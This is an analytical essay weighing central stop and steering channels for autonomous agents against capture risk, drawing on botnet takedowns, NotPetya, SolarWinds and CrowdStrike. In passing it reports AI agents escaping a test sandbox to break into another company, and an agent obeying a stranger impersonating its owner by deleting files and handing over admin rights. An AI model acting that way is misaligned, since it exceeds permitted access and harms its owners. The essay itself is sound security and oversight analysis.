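# Does a central command channel make autonomous agents safer, or give an attacker one thing to capture?

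## What a command channel is and what it means to capture one

An autonomous agent is software or a machine that takes many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. An AI system that orders supplies for a company is an agent, and so is a program that infects a computer and then works through a list of tasks. People who run agents can control them in two ways. They can send messages that stop or redirect an agent while it runs, or they can set limits before it starts that work without any message, such as a budget or an end date.

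A command channel is any route by which someone outside an agent can change what it does while it runs. Someone captures the channel when they control it without being entitled to, or when they are entitled to control it but use it for an illegitimate end. For example, a thief captures it by logging in with an administrator's stolen password. An administrator who uses their own login to rob customers has also captured it, and a password check won't detect this.

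*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt running machines, distinguishes the two main parts of an AI agent. A language model produces text, and a conventional program holds the passwords and accounts and carries out what the text requests. When a model "sends an email", it only writes the request, and the program sends the email. Someone can therefore halt the agent without touching the model, by revoking the program's password, closing its account or cutting its connection. The same arrangement can help an intruder, because whoever controls the program controls the accounts.

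### Three things people call a kill switch

The phrase "kill switch" covers mechanisms that have little in common. Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tested a hard stop, a spending ceiling, a pause that waits for human approval and a breaker that trips when an agent repeats itself. The hard stop works only if somebody outside sends an order, while the ceiling works without anyone's involvement. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, complains that lawmakers who want such switches haven't made clear what the switches would shut off.

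A stop channel is a command channel that can only halt, pause or restrict an agent, like a switch that cuts power to every machine in a factory. A steering channel can give an agent new instructions, goals or code, as a software update service does. Every steering channel can also stop an agent, because "do nothing" is an instruction. A self-limiting agent is bounded in advance by a budget, a narrow scope or an end date. These limits are not a channel, and they hold even when nobody can reach the agent.

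A lease is permission to act that lapses after a fixed time unless someone renews it. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed by Hall in September 2026 for *What even is an AI kill switch?*, suggested building one into data-centre chips. The authorities would send each chip a message every minute, and a chip that missed its message would stop. This reverses the usual default, under which a machine runs until someone orders it to stop, but the chips still depend on an outside party. Whoever sends the renewals can stop every chip by withholding them, and an intruder who takes over the sender can keep a system running when its owner wants it stopped.

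A quorum divides the power to command among *n* separate holders, so that an order takes effect only if at least *k* of them approve it. With five holders and a quorum of three, an intruder has to get three of them to approve an order, but a legitimate order fails whenever three are out of reach.

All of these designs need a safe state, the condition a system should enter when someone stops it or it loses contact. An escalator's safe state is standing still. A chemical plant has to be shut down in a set order, because an abrupt halt can cause the release it was supposed to prevent. An AI agent halted halfway through a transaction may have paid for goods without arranging delivery. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk systems be able to halt "in a safe state" but, as Perez points out, doesn't define one.

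### Where a stop takes hold, and who holds it

An AI system depends on several layers of equipment and software, and it can be stopped at any of them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, November 2026), an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes "intervention levels" that run from hardware and physical infrastructure to networks and software. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the parties with technical control of the switch at that level. An owner need not be the company that built the AI system or the one that uses it.

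The table combines those levels with the owners and gaps that Perez lists for a running AI agent. Its hardware row describes proposals, including one in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) for hardware that blocks jobs that fail an authentication check.

| Level | A narrow stop | A broad stop | Who usually controls it | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
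| Hardware | A chip refuses one job | All chips of a type halt when renewals cease | Chip maker or regulator | Work on chips without the mechanism |
| Infrastructure | Unplug one chip or server | Cut power to a data centre | Data-centre operator, cloud company or utility | The agent's program, if it runs on another firm's server |
| Network | Block one address | Cut connections among many addresses | Whoever runs the network | Traffic that finds another route |
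| Software | Suspend one account or one tool | Stop the model answering anyone | Model provider, or the company using the agent | Orders the agent has already sent |

The right choice depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of a criminal who misuses a commercial AI model. The provider can block that person's address or restrict the account. If an agent escapes from a closed test environment without its operator noticing, several owners may need to make broader stops at once, and they have to find one another first. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is technically trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

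A broad shutdown command also affects systems and people it wasn't aimed at. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns against housing AI chips alongside other important computing, since cutting power to the building shuts down both. An owner may have no narrower option. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The more a command can shut down, the more damage it does when used by mistake and the more an attacker gains by capturing it.

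### Four ways a channel can turn out

A correct stop halts an agent that needed halting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists three conditions for this to work: people must identify the dangerous activity in time, they must be able to trace it to components within their reach, and interrupting it must not create a worse hazard. Even a correct stop does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending messages or payments.

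A missed stop is one that was needed but did not happen. In Perez's plainest case, which involves no AI, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston in February 2026, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Perez also had two language models code about 1,400 reported incidents of harm involving AI systems. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that the study retained, nothing stopped the system. This shows that missed stops are common, though the figure probably overstates how often stops fail, because a database of harms leaves out cases where a quick stop prevented harm.

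A false stop is one that should not have happened, whether error or attack caused it. Washington's transit authority once kept its escalator stop buttons inconspicuous because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Any design that makes a stop easier to trigger faces some version of this tradeoff between allowing quick emergency stops and preventing false ones.

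In the fourth outcome, an intruder steers the agent. Perez describes how a stranger changed his display name to that of an AI agent's owner and started giving orders. The agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges. The shutdown alone would have been a false stop, but the transfer of privileges was steering, and it gave the stranger powers that lasted beyond the conversation.

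Steering by an intruder is usually the worst of the four. A false stop loses the work the agents would have done and may cause damage of its own, but people tend to notice when a whole fleet stops. An intruder who steers can make all the agents at once do anything they are permitted to do, and the activity can pass for normal work. If the owner's stop order travels by the same channel, the intruder can block that too. A false stop can be worse than steering where stopping is itself dangerous, as when an intruder shuts down a hospital's systems or a city's water supply.

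### A company with 1,000 purchasing agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents that buy parts for its factories, and it can choose among three designs for controlling them. Under central control, one server sends every agent its instructions and can halt any or all of them, and no other limits apply. The second design has fixed limits and no server. Each agent can spend at most $2,000 a day, can buy only from listed suppliers, and loses its permission to buy after five days, when staff issue new permissions. The third design has both the server and the limits, and the company's bank enforces the limits so that the server cannot raise them.

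| Event | Central control | Fixed limits only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent misbehaves | Staff halt it once they notice; until then its losses have no ceiling | It can lose up to $10,000, and nobody can end it sooner | Staff halt it; $10,000 is the most it can lose if they don't notice |
| The link to the server fails | All 1,000 halt, or all carry on with nobody able to stop them | Nothing changes | Agents carry on within their limits, and nobody can halt them early |
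| An intruder takes over the server | The intruder directs 1,000 agents with all the money they can reach | No server exists; the intruder has to attack agents one by one | The intruder directs 1,000 agents, up to $2 million a day and $10 million in all |

Two of these cells depend on the safe state the company chose in advance for agents that lose the link. Under central control, if agents halt when the link fails, anyone who can cut it can idle the whole fleet, and if they carry on, anyone who can cut it can prevent a stop. The third design requires the same choice, and its entry in the table is for agents that carry on, because the limits cap what they can lose.

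Fixed limits look strong in the table partly because its first row has only one faulty agent. If all 1,000 agents misread the same price list and each spent its full allowance on the wrong part from an approved supplier, none would exceed its limit, and the company would lose $2 million a day until the permissions ran out. A central server could stop the agents within minutes. In practice, a limits-only design would also have some central control. A bank that can freeze the company's account has a stop channel over every agent, and an intruder who compromises the staff who issue each new batch can tamper with 1,000 agents at a time.

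### The argument to test

The case against a central channel rests on four premises.

1. A channel stops harm that limits set in advance would miss.
2. Whoever holds the channel holds every agent on it.
3. Channels do get captured.
4. The loss from capture can exceed the harm that the channel prevents.

Premise 1 is a concession to supporters of kill switches, who build on it. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), a US congressman's case for a law requiring kill switches, starts from an incident in July 2026. AI agents under test at OpenAI broke out of a sandbox, a sealed environment, and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The sandbox was a limit set in advance, and it failed. It is less clear that a kill switch at OpenAI would have done better, since Hugging Face ended the intrusion with its own defences and OpenAI traced it to its own agents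 four days later.

The remaining premises come mostly from critics. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece for CyberScoop, calls a mandatory switch a deliberate vulnerability that attackers will look for and defenders will more often than not fail to protect. O'Grady's precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. Within a year, researchers had found a serious flaw in it. O'Grady grants that the analogy is limited, because the chip put the secrecy of messages at risk, whereas a kill switch puts a system's ability to run at risk. The Clipper Chip case also shows only that researchers found a flaw, while Premise 3 needs cases in which an intruder took command of a fleet.

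Premise 2 is nearly true by definition for the server in the example. It is weaker if the company splits the fleet among several servers, requires a quorum, or lets the server stop agents but not steer them.

Premise 4 says only that the loss *can* be larger, and that is too weak to settle anything, because a rare disaster may still be worth risking for a frequent benefit. The comparison needs rates. Let *N* be the number of times a year the channel stops harm that the limits would have missed, *H* the average harm it averts each time, *C* the yearly chance of capture and *L* the loss if capture happens. Leaving aside false stops and running costs, the channel is worth having when

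*N × H > C × L*.

If the company's server stops ten shared faults a year and saves $50,000 each time, it is worth $500,000 a year. With both the server and the limits, captures that cost the full $10 million outweigh that benefit if they happen more than once every twenty years. Without the limits, if the intruder reaches $50 million, the break-even rate is one capture per century.

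## Botnets: what happens when someone else takes the controls

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and can control remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Each computer runs an agent, a program that steals passwords, sends spam or does some other job. The agents regularly contact the criminals' servers for new instructions, which gives the criminals a channel for steering all of them.

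Botnets are a useful test of Premises 2 and 3 because outsiders regularly try to capture them. When police or security researchers take over a botnet's servers, they act as the attackers, and what they can then do to the infected machines shows how exposed the design was. Takedowns therefore provide examples of captured fleets, which the Clipper Chip case lacked. Botnets are an imperfect comparison for legitimate fleets because police can seize a server with a warrant, which a thief can't do, and because botnet operators expect attacks and prepare for them better than many businesses do. Failed takedowns probably get less publicity than successful ones, so these cases can't provide an estimate of *C*, the yearly chance of capture.

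### Emotet

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details. Its operators later used it to break into computers and sold the access to other criminals, some of whom installed ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a joint announcement with Europol, describes a network of several hundred servers around the world. Some managed the infected machines, and others infected new ones or served the criminals who bought access. The operators divided the work among the servers partly to make a takedown harder.

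Investigators identified about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected with Emotet between April 2020 and mid-January 2021, according to the US Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. An earlier infection, in 2017, disabled a North Carolina school district's network for about two weeks and cost the district more than $1.4 million.

In January 2021, authorities from eight countries took control of the servers and brought the network down "from the inside", as Eurojust put it. Police outside the United States, working with the FBI, replaced the malware on servers in their own territory with their own file. The infected machines downloaded it as a routine update, and the operators could no longer reach them. The police had locked the operators out through the system the operators had built to change the program on every machine. Having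 hundreds of servers didn't prevent this, because the machines accepted whatever the update servers supplied.

The file also uninstalled Emotet at a preset time, 1 p.m. on 25 April 2021 by each computer's own clock. In SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*, the German federal police, who led this step, answered a question about the three-month wait by pointing to an earlier statement. They had said that the malware was in quarantine and that they needed to identify the affected systems to secure evidence and let owners clean up fully. Counts of the affected systems vary widely. The German police mentioned more than 50,000 that they had redirected to their own servers, while SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* put the clean-up at roughly one million computers.

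The uninstall order stopped Emotet from starting up, but it left behind some of Emotet's files and any other malware that criminals had installed through Emotet. Researchers were already seeing more activity from two rivals, BazarCall and IcedID. Although police had taken the whole botnet from its operators, Emotet returned in November 2021 with new servers and newly infected machines.

### Coreflood and PlugX

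Coreflood was much easier to take over. On 12 April 2011 the US government seized five servers that controlled hundreds of thousands of infected computers and, with a federal court's permission, set up two substitutes. When an infected computer in the United States made contact, the substitute sent the malware a command to stop running. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) explains that the botnet was old and, unlike many newer ones, did not check that commands came from its controllers.

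Each stop lasted only until the computer restarted, when Coreflood tried to run again, so the US government had to keep repeating the stop command. After ten days, the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) reported that the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90% in the United States, measured by how often infected machines made contact.

The memorandum treats this as proof that the court's order worked, but the stop commands were probably only part of the reason. By its own figures, the botnet also shrank by more than 75% abroad, where the government sent no stop commands. Without its servers, Coreflood could no longer update itself, so antivirus companies could catch up with it. Owners were also starting to hear that their computers were infected. The stop commands did give victims time to respond. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000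 of its 14,000 computers and could concentrate on repairs because the malware was no longer sending data out.

Fourteen years later, much the same approach worked on PlugX, malware used by Chinese state-sponsored hackers. One version spread on flash drives and reported to a single internet address. In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address for $7, according to The Record's *PlugX malware infections more than 170 countries*. Botconf's *Unplugging PlugX*, a summary of the researchers' conference talk, warns that although the botnet seemed dead, anyone who acquired the server could send the infected computers any command. This is better evidence for Premise 3 than a police seizure, because Sekoia had no powers that a criminal lacks.

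Cleaning the machines took much longer than capturing the channel. US authorities obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, eleven months after the capture. By the time the last one expired in January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

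### Botnets with signed orders

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If a machine obeys only signed orders, an intruder who takes over its server can listen to it and block its owner's messages, but can't give it instructions.

Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, had this protection. Its author also kept changing the addresses where the machines looked for orders. Early versions tried 250 web addresses a day, and the author needed to register only one, while defenders had to block them all. The Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies, researchers and internet registries, almost always succeeded. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that the author still moved nearly a million machines to a new version,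 which chose from 50,000 addresses a day. The alliance had less than three weeks to arrange blocking with more than 100 countries.

The group kept the worm's author from reaching most of the infected machines, but it could not order the worm to remove itself. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, studied records of infected machines contacting the group's servers between February 2009 and September 2014. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. Several countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers, but the centres had no visible effect on the clean-up rate.

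Gameover Zeus, which emerged in 2011, infected between 500,000 and a million computers and caused more than $100 million in losses, mostly by stealing bank logins. Infected machines passed orders to one another, and the operators signed the most important ones. Shadowserver's *Gameover Zeus Cryptolocker* classes it as a single centralised botnet despite its peer-to-peer structure.

Disrupting GameOver Zeus in May 2014 took police from more than ten countries and help from at least 15 companies and research groups, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*. CrowdStrike, one of those companies, describes months of technical and legal preparation in *GameOver* (2014). By July all or nearly all of the active machines were out of the criminals' control, but the number infected had fallen by only 31%,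 according to the Department's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. A year later Asghari and colleagues described the operation as more of a "tug of war" than a definitive takedown.

Mozi, which infected home routers and cameras, was even less centralised. Every infected device carried a copy of the malware and could pass it on, so police had no download server to seize. China arrested its creators in 2021, The Record reports, but the botnet kept running. In August 2023, its activity collapsed in India and, a week later, in China. *Who killed Mozi?*, published on WeLiveSecurity by the security company ESET, traces the collapse to an update, signed with the correct private key, that shut down the malware and replaced it. ESET suspects that the update came from either the creators or Chinese police who had forced them to cooperate. The key gave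 its holder central control of a botnet that had no central server.

That stop did not last. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, counted an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day in 2025, not far below the roughly 17,000 that earlier researchers measured in 2022. This count and the collapse ESET reported can both be right, because an order sent in 2023 could not stop a device that caught the original malware in 2025. Half of the infections in the study lasted less than about ten and a half hours, but the total held steady because infected devices kept finding vulnerable ones. Only the old instructions are still circulating, and *MoZombie* concludes that Mozi's operators could revive the botnet.

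Mohammed and colleagues also found that the network depended on a few devices. Only 83 devices, 0.02% of the total, stayed active throughout the measurements, and 71% of the others had them in their contact lists. These 83 had become hubs that defenders could target, even though the network was designed without a centre.

### Signing against spreading out

The table compares the six botnets by who could command the machines and what it took to stop them.

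| Botnet | Who could give orders | What stopping it took | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreflood | Whoever held its servers | One court's permission and two substitute servers | About a tenth of US activity after ten days |
| Emotet | Whoever held its update servers | Joint action by eight countries | Other malware on cleaned machines, and a new Emotet within the year |
| PlugX | Whoever held one address | $7, then warrants or official approval in each country | Machines in countries that didn't take part |
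| Conficker | The holder of the key | Blocking up to 50,000 addresses a day | Nearly a million machines after six years |
| Gameover Zeus | The holder of the key, for important orders | More than ten countries and months of preparation | 69% of infected machines in July 2014 |
| Mozi | The holder of the key | One signed update | About 12,500 active hosts a day in 2025 |

The number of servers explains little of this pattern. Emotet had hundreds, and the police could still send its machines an update. The first versions of Conficker used what Asghari and colleagues call a centralised system, yet the defenders who held its addresses could only keep its author out. These six cases don't fully separate the effects of signatures and peer-to-peer control, because Gameover Zeus and Mozi used both. Emotet also shows that a signature doesn't help if the key is on the server that an intruder takes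 over.

Premise 2 therefore needs a qualification. In Coreflood, Emotet and PlugX, whoever controlled the channel controlled every agent, but where the owners signed their orders, control required the key. If the company with 1,000 purchasing agents signed its instructions and kept the key off the server, an intruder on the server could no longer direct the agents' spending. At worst, the intruder could block the company's stop orders, so what the agents did when they lost contact would matter a great deal. This protection fails if someone steals the key or its holder abuses it.

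The same evidence suggests that signed commands can be worse for the public. Coreflood and PlugX were easy to stop because anyone who took over the server could control them, while Conficker's signatures helped to keep it on people's computers for years. If a company's agents were causing harm and the company had lost its signing key or refused to use it, the signatures that kept attackers out would also block anyone trying to help. The authorities would have to compel the keyholder to act, as may have happened with Mozi, or cut the agents off.

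### WannaCry and the stop that anyone could use

WannaCry, ransomware that spread from computer to computer on its own, hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries on 12 May 2017, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) into its effects on England's National Health Service. Before locking a computer's files, it tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and it quit if the address answered. That afternoon Marcus Hutchins, a researcher who routinely registered such addresses to count infected machines, noticed this one and registered it. This stopped the ransomware from locking any more computers, although Hutchins didn't yet know it.

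MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), Hutchins's own account, describes how he registered the address without knowing that it was a stop channel. A colleague who had read the code reported that the registration had set off the encryption, and Hutchins panicked for a few minutes before running the malware twice and finding that the opposite was true.

The benefit was large but hard to measure. WannaCry locked 34 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, out of devices. Another 21 trusts were not locked out but had systems that contacted the address, and some of these probably caught the malware after Hutchins had disarmed it. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimates that 16 million ransoms were averted in two weeks, but that figure comes from the company whose platform hosted the address.

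Another 46 trusts reported disruption but were not infected. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because central advice came too late. Some of those shutdowns were probably unnecessary, and a trusted central channel could have prevented them.

Stopping WannaCry took no password or signature, probably by accident. Hutchins and Sophos both think its creators more likely meant the check to hide the malware from researchers than to serve as an off switch. Stopping the program did good only because the program was harmful. If the purchasing company's agents had the same feature, a stranger could idle all 1,000 of them by buying a web address.

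Hutchins's address could only stop WannaCry. Someone who captured it could not have made the ransomware do anything new, but they could have disabled the stop. BGR's *Hackers Are Trying To Bring The WannaCry Ransomware Back From The Dead* recounts how attackers were trying to knock the address offline within days, and IBTimes UK's *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch* describes an apparent attempt to steal it. Defenders had to keep the address working, because the ransomware could have started spreading again if either attempt had succeeded.

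They also had no control over new versions. Hutchins warned that the malware's authors could remove the check. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that used a different address, which the company then registered.

### Orders to strangers' computers

WannaCry was already checking for a web address, and registering that address only answered the check. Police who send a stop or uninstall order go further by making other people's computers carry out a command, usually without asking the owners first. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted by SearchSecurity, called pushing code through a botnet a "thorny topic" even when the intentions are good. It pointed out that the US affidavit on Emotet specifies that foreign police, not FBI agents, had replaced the malware. The sender also can't be sure what each computer is used for, and an order that is harmless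 on a home laptop might do harm in a hospital.

Governments have responded by setting limits on themselves. In the Coreflood case, the US government promised to record only the address, port and time of each contact, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Coreflood dries up* (2011). It planned to uninstall the malware only where an identified owner had agreed in writing. For PlugX, the FBI tested the delete command for side effects, then relied on warrants and notified owners through their internet providers. Between 2011 and 2025, a judge's approval replaced the owner's consent as the condition for removal. This let the FBI clean computers whose owners it could never have persuaded one by one, but owners lost their say even though they bore the risk of a mistake.

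The argument for removing malware without the owner's consent is that leaving it in place carries risks. An infected computer stays open to whoever next takes over the malware's command channel, as computers infected with PlugX did, and it may attract other criminals. Asghari and colleagues found that Conficker and Gameover Zeus infections overlapped. Waiting for owners to clean up left Conficker on nearly a million machines. On that evidence, sending a tested removal command, with court approval and notice to the owner, seems better than leaving the malware in place, at least where the command only deletes the malware.

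The Mozi shutdown had none of those safeguards. An unknown sender disabled some services on other people's devices and left behind software that had the same foothold as the original malware. If the update had broken a router, its owner would have had no one to complain to.

A warrant also has no force outside the country that issued it. Sekoia's researchers worried about the legality of cleaning machines all over the world, so they left the decision to each country, an approach they called "sovereign disinfection". They built a website where national authorities could choose which networks to clean, and they mostly used a simple self-delete command rather than a more intrusive method that would also have cleaned infected flash drives. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 expressed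 interest in removing them, and 10 went ahead.

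## Software updates and remote management: trusted channels turned against their users

To clean up PlugX, the police had to use a channel that hackers had built. Software companies have their own channels into their customers' machines, and most customers want them to have this access. An over-the-air update is new code that a manufacturer sends over a network to a phone, car or router. Remote management gives an organisation similar control over its own equipment, so its IT staff can use one console to install programs on thousands of laptops, change their settings, or erase a lost one. Updates and remote management are both steering channels, and can reach a whole fleet within minutes.

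### What the channels are for

Programmers keep finding security flaws in software after releasing it, and a fix does nothing until it reaches the machine. Limits set in advance can only partly protect against these flaws, because nobody knows about them when the limits are set.

WannaCry gives some idea of what missing fixes cost. Every NHS organisation it infected was running a version of Windows that was unpatched or that Microsoft no longer supported, according to the National Audit Office. The health service's IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April 2017 telling organisations to install the fix, but the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the cost at £92 million (£19 million in lost care and £73 million in IT work), with more than 19,000 appointments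 cancelled.

That estimate is rough because nobody collected cost data during the attack. The department assumed that WannaCry had disrupted 1% of care for a week, then guessed how much IT help each organisation had needed. Missing updates were also only partly to blame, since better-managed firewalls would have protected the unpatched machines.

In more recent data from many more organisations, 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, and flaws overtook stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years. These figures come from Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a summary of the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches. Prompt updating might not have prevented all of these breaches, since some of the flaws may have had no fix when attackers used them. But many organisations are slow even when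 a fix exists. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those already in use by attackers, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

Verizon also warns that AI has cut the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. If so, a company that takes 43 days to patch a flaw is exposed for nearly all of that time, and a channel that installs fixes automatically within a day removes most of that exposure. This strongly supports Premise 1, that a channel stops harm that limits set in advance would miss.

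### Captured updates: NotPetya and SolarWinds

M.E.Doc is an accounting program that businesses in Ukraine use to deal with the tax authorities. About 80% of them had it in 2017, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection*. On 27 June that year, an intruder who controlled the program's update server used it to spread NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware but gave victims no way to recover their files. Talos' security researchers, who helped the program's maker investigate, saw newly infected organisations only during a period of about three hours and twenty minutes. In that time the attack hit more than 2,000 companies in Ukraine alone.

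The damage went well beyond Ukraine. NotPetya cost three victims together nearly $1 billion, according to *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, the U.S. Department of Justice's 2020 announcement of an indictment of Russian military intelligence officers. One of the three, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, lost the use of its surgery, cardiology and radiology computers for about a week. These figures come from prosecutors, but victims have reported losses on a similar scale. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, SecurityWeek reports, and put its loss at $250–300 million even though staff processed 80% of the usual volume by hand. The White House said the attack caused billions of dollars in damage across three continents.

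In the purchasing example, the loss from capture, *L*, could not exceed what the company's own agents could spend. Losses from NotPetya had no such limit, because the malware could keep spreading once it was inside a network. By capturing a small Kyiv software company's update channel, attackers could close operating theatres in Pennsylvania, and the hospital could not have learned of that risk from the company's contracts with Ukrainian accountants.

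The intruder had also been in place for more than ten weeks before the attack, while the accounting software kept working normally. Talos lists three M.E.Doc updates, the first on 14 April, that contained a backdoor that could collect data from customers and run any code on their machines. Talos was puzzled that anyone would give up such valuable access in a single noisy attack, and suspected that the intruder had equally good access elsewhere or could easily get it.

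The intruders who captured SolarWinds' updates in 2020 wanted to spy. SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that monitors corporate networks, and for several months it unknowingly sent out tampered versions. That December, the company told the US securities regulator that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed them. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had compromised. The intruders could therefore have entered thousands of other networks but chose not to, and every customer who had installed the update had to find out whether the intruders had entered theirs.

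### Captured management tools: Kaseya, Viasat and Stryker

Kaseya makes a remote-management tool that IT contractors use to look after other companies' computers. In July 2021 criminals used it to install ransomware. By Kaseya's count the attack hit fewer than 60 of its direct customers, but many of these were contractors, and through them it reached as many as 1,500 businesses. A dentist or a shop among those businesses may never have heard of Kaseya, or known that its computers depended on Kaseya's security as well as the contractor's.

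On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, an intruder reached the part of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet network that staff used to manage customers' modems. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), the intruder then sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data that the modems needed to connect. Large numbers of modems across much of Europe went offline within about 45 minutes, and tens of thousands did not try to reconnect.

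Viasat found no sign that the intruder had tampered with the modems' software or used its update system. Extra checks on updates would have made no difference, because management commands gave the intruder another way to reach the modems. The attack also cut the channel Viasat would normally have used to repair them. A factory reset could restore a modem fully, and some received a fix over the air, but by the end of March the company had shipped nearly 30,000 replacements.

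The outage also affected equipment unrelated to home broadband. One fifth of the wind turbines that Enercon operated in Germany lost remote command and control, according to Aerospace America, which cites a Johns Hopkins paper. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents* gives the number as 5,800 and calls it a malfunction, which is too strong a word, since Enercon said at the time that the turbines kept generating power on automatic control. They could run without remote monitoring because engineers had given them a safe state that didn't depend on the satellite link.

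More recently, in March 2026, an intruder at Stryker, an American medical technology company, used the company's own Microsoft systems to erase tens of thousands of employees' devices remotely (Paganini, 2026, *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*). Companies want this ability because it protects the data on a lost or stolen phone. There was no evidence of malware, according to ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026), so antivirus software would have had nothing to find. Stryker said its medical devices were safe to use, but its electronic ordering system went down and customers had to order through sales representatives.

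Other details of the Stryker attack are less certain. Reports that the intruder erased nearly 80,000 devices in three hours trace back to one unnamed source quoted by the news site BleepingComputer. SOCRadar, a security company, notes that Stryker has not publicly confirmed the full account of how the attack happened. Handala, a pro-Palestinian hacking group, claimed responsibility and said it might also have taken 50 terabytes of data, though the group is the only source for the data claim.

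### An outage with no attacker

CrowdStrike sells a program that watches computers for signs of an attack. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent new detection rules to its customers' Windows machines. One rule made the program try to read a 21st piece of information when it had received only 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes. By then they had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but about a hundred times the highest figure reported for Stryker.

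CrowdStrike caused this false stop by mistake, through a channel that it was entitled to use and that nobody had captured. No attacker in these cases caused a stop on the same scale. Ten days later, about 99% of the machines were back online. Recovery was probably easier than after an attack, because CrowdStrike wanted the machines to work and told everyone what had gone wrong. An intruder would have picked the worst moment and tried to prevent repairs.

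CrowdStrike had precautions that might have caught the error, but it applied them to new versions of its program and not to its detection rules. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and that customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules skipped these steps because CrowdStrike wanted to respond quickly to new threats. The review stresses that the rules were configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver". This may explain why they got lighter treatment, but the faulty rules still crashed machines. Any file that changes what a machine does is part of the command channel, even if its maker classifies it as data.

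Mistakes like this belong in the comparison of benefit and risk, which so far has left out false stops. Let *F* be the number of damaging mistakes that the channel's rightful holder makes in a year, and *M* the average loss from each. The channel is then worth having when

*N × H > C × L + F × M*.

In the purchasing example, the server was worth $500,000 a year. Suppose that once every four years the company's own staff send out a bad instruction that costs $1 million. This takes $250,000 a year off the benefit, even if the server is perfectly protected against intruders. If a capture costs $10 million, the company can now tolerate one every forty years instead of one every twenty.

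### A colleague's password

In early 2010, customers of the Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, began calling to say their cars wouldn't start or their horns wouldn't stop. The dealership had fitted the cars with devices that let it block the ignition if a buyer fell behind on payments, and sound the horn to help find a car the buyer was hiding. Police accused a 20-year-old former employee of using a colleague's password to trigger the devices in more than 100 cars, according to *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010). Some drivers missed work and lost pay, and others had to call tow trucks.

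The dealership had closed the man's own account when he lost his job. Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* quotes a report that the man got in through another employee's account and found a list of all 1,100 customers whose cars had the device. The system could not tell him apart from the colleague, who was entitled to use it. The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reports that staff at first blamed mechanical faults, and that the trouble ended only when the dealership reset its passwords.

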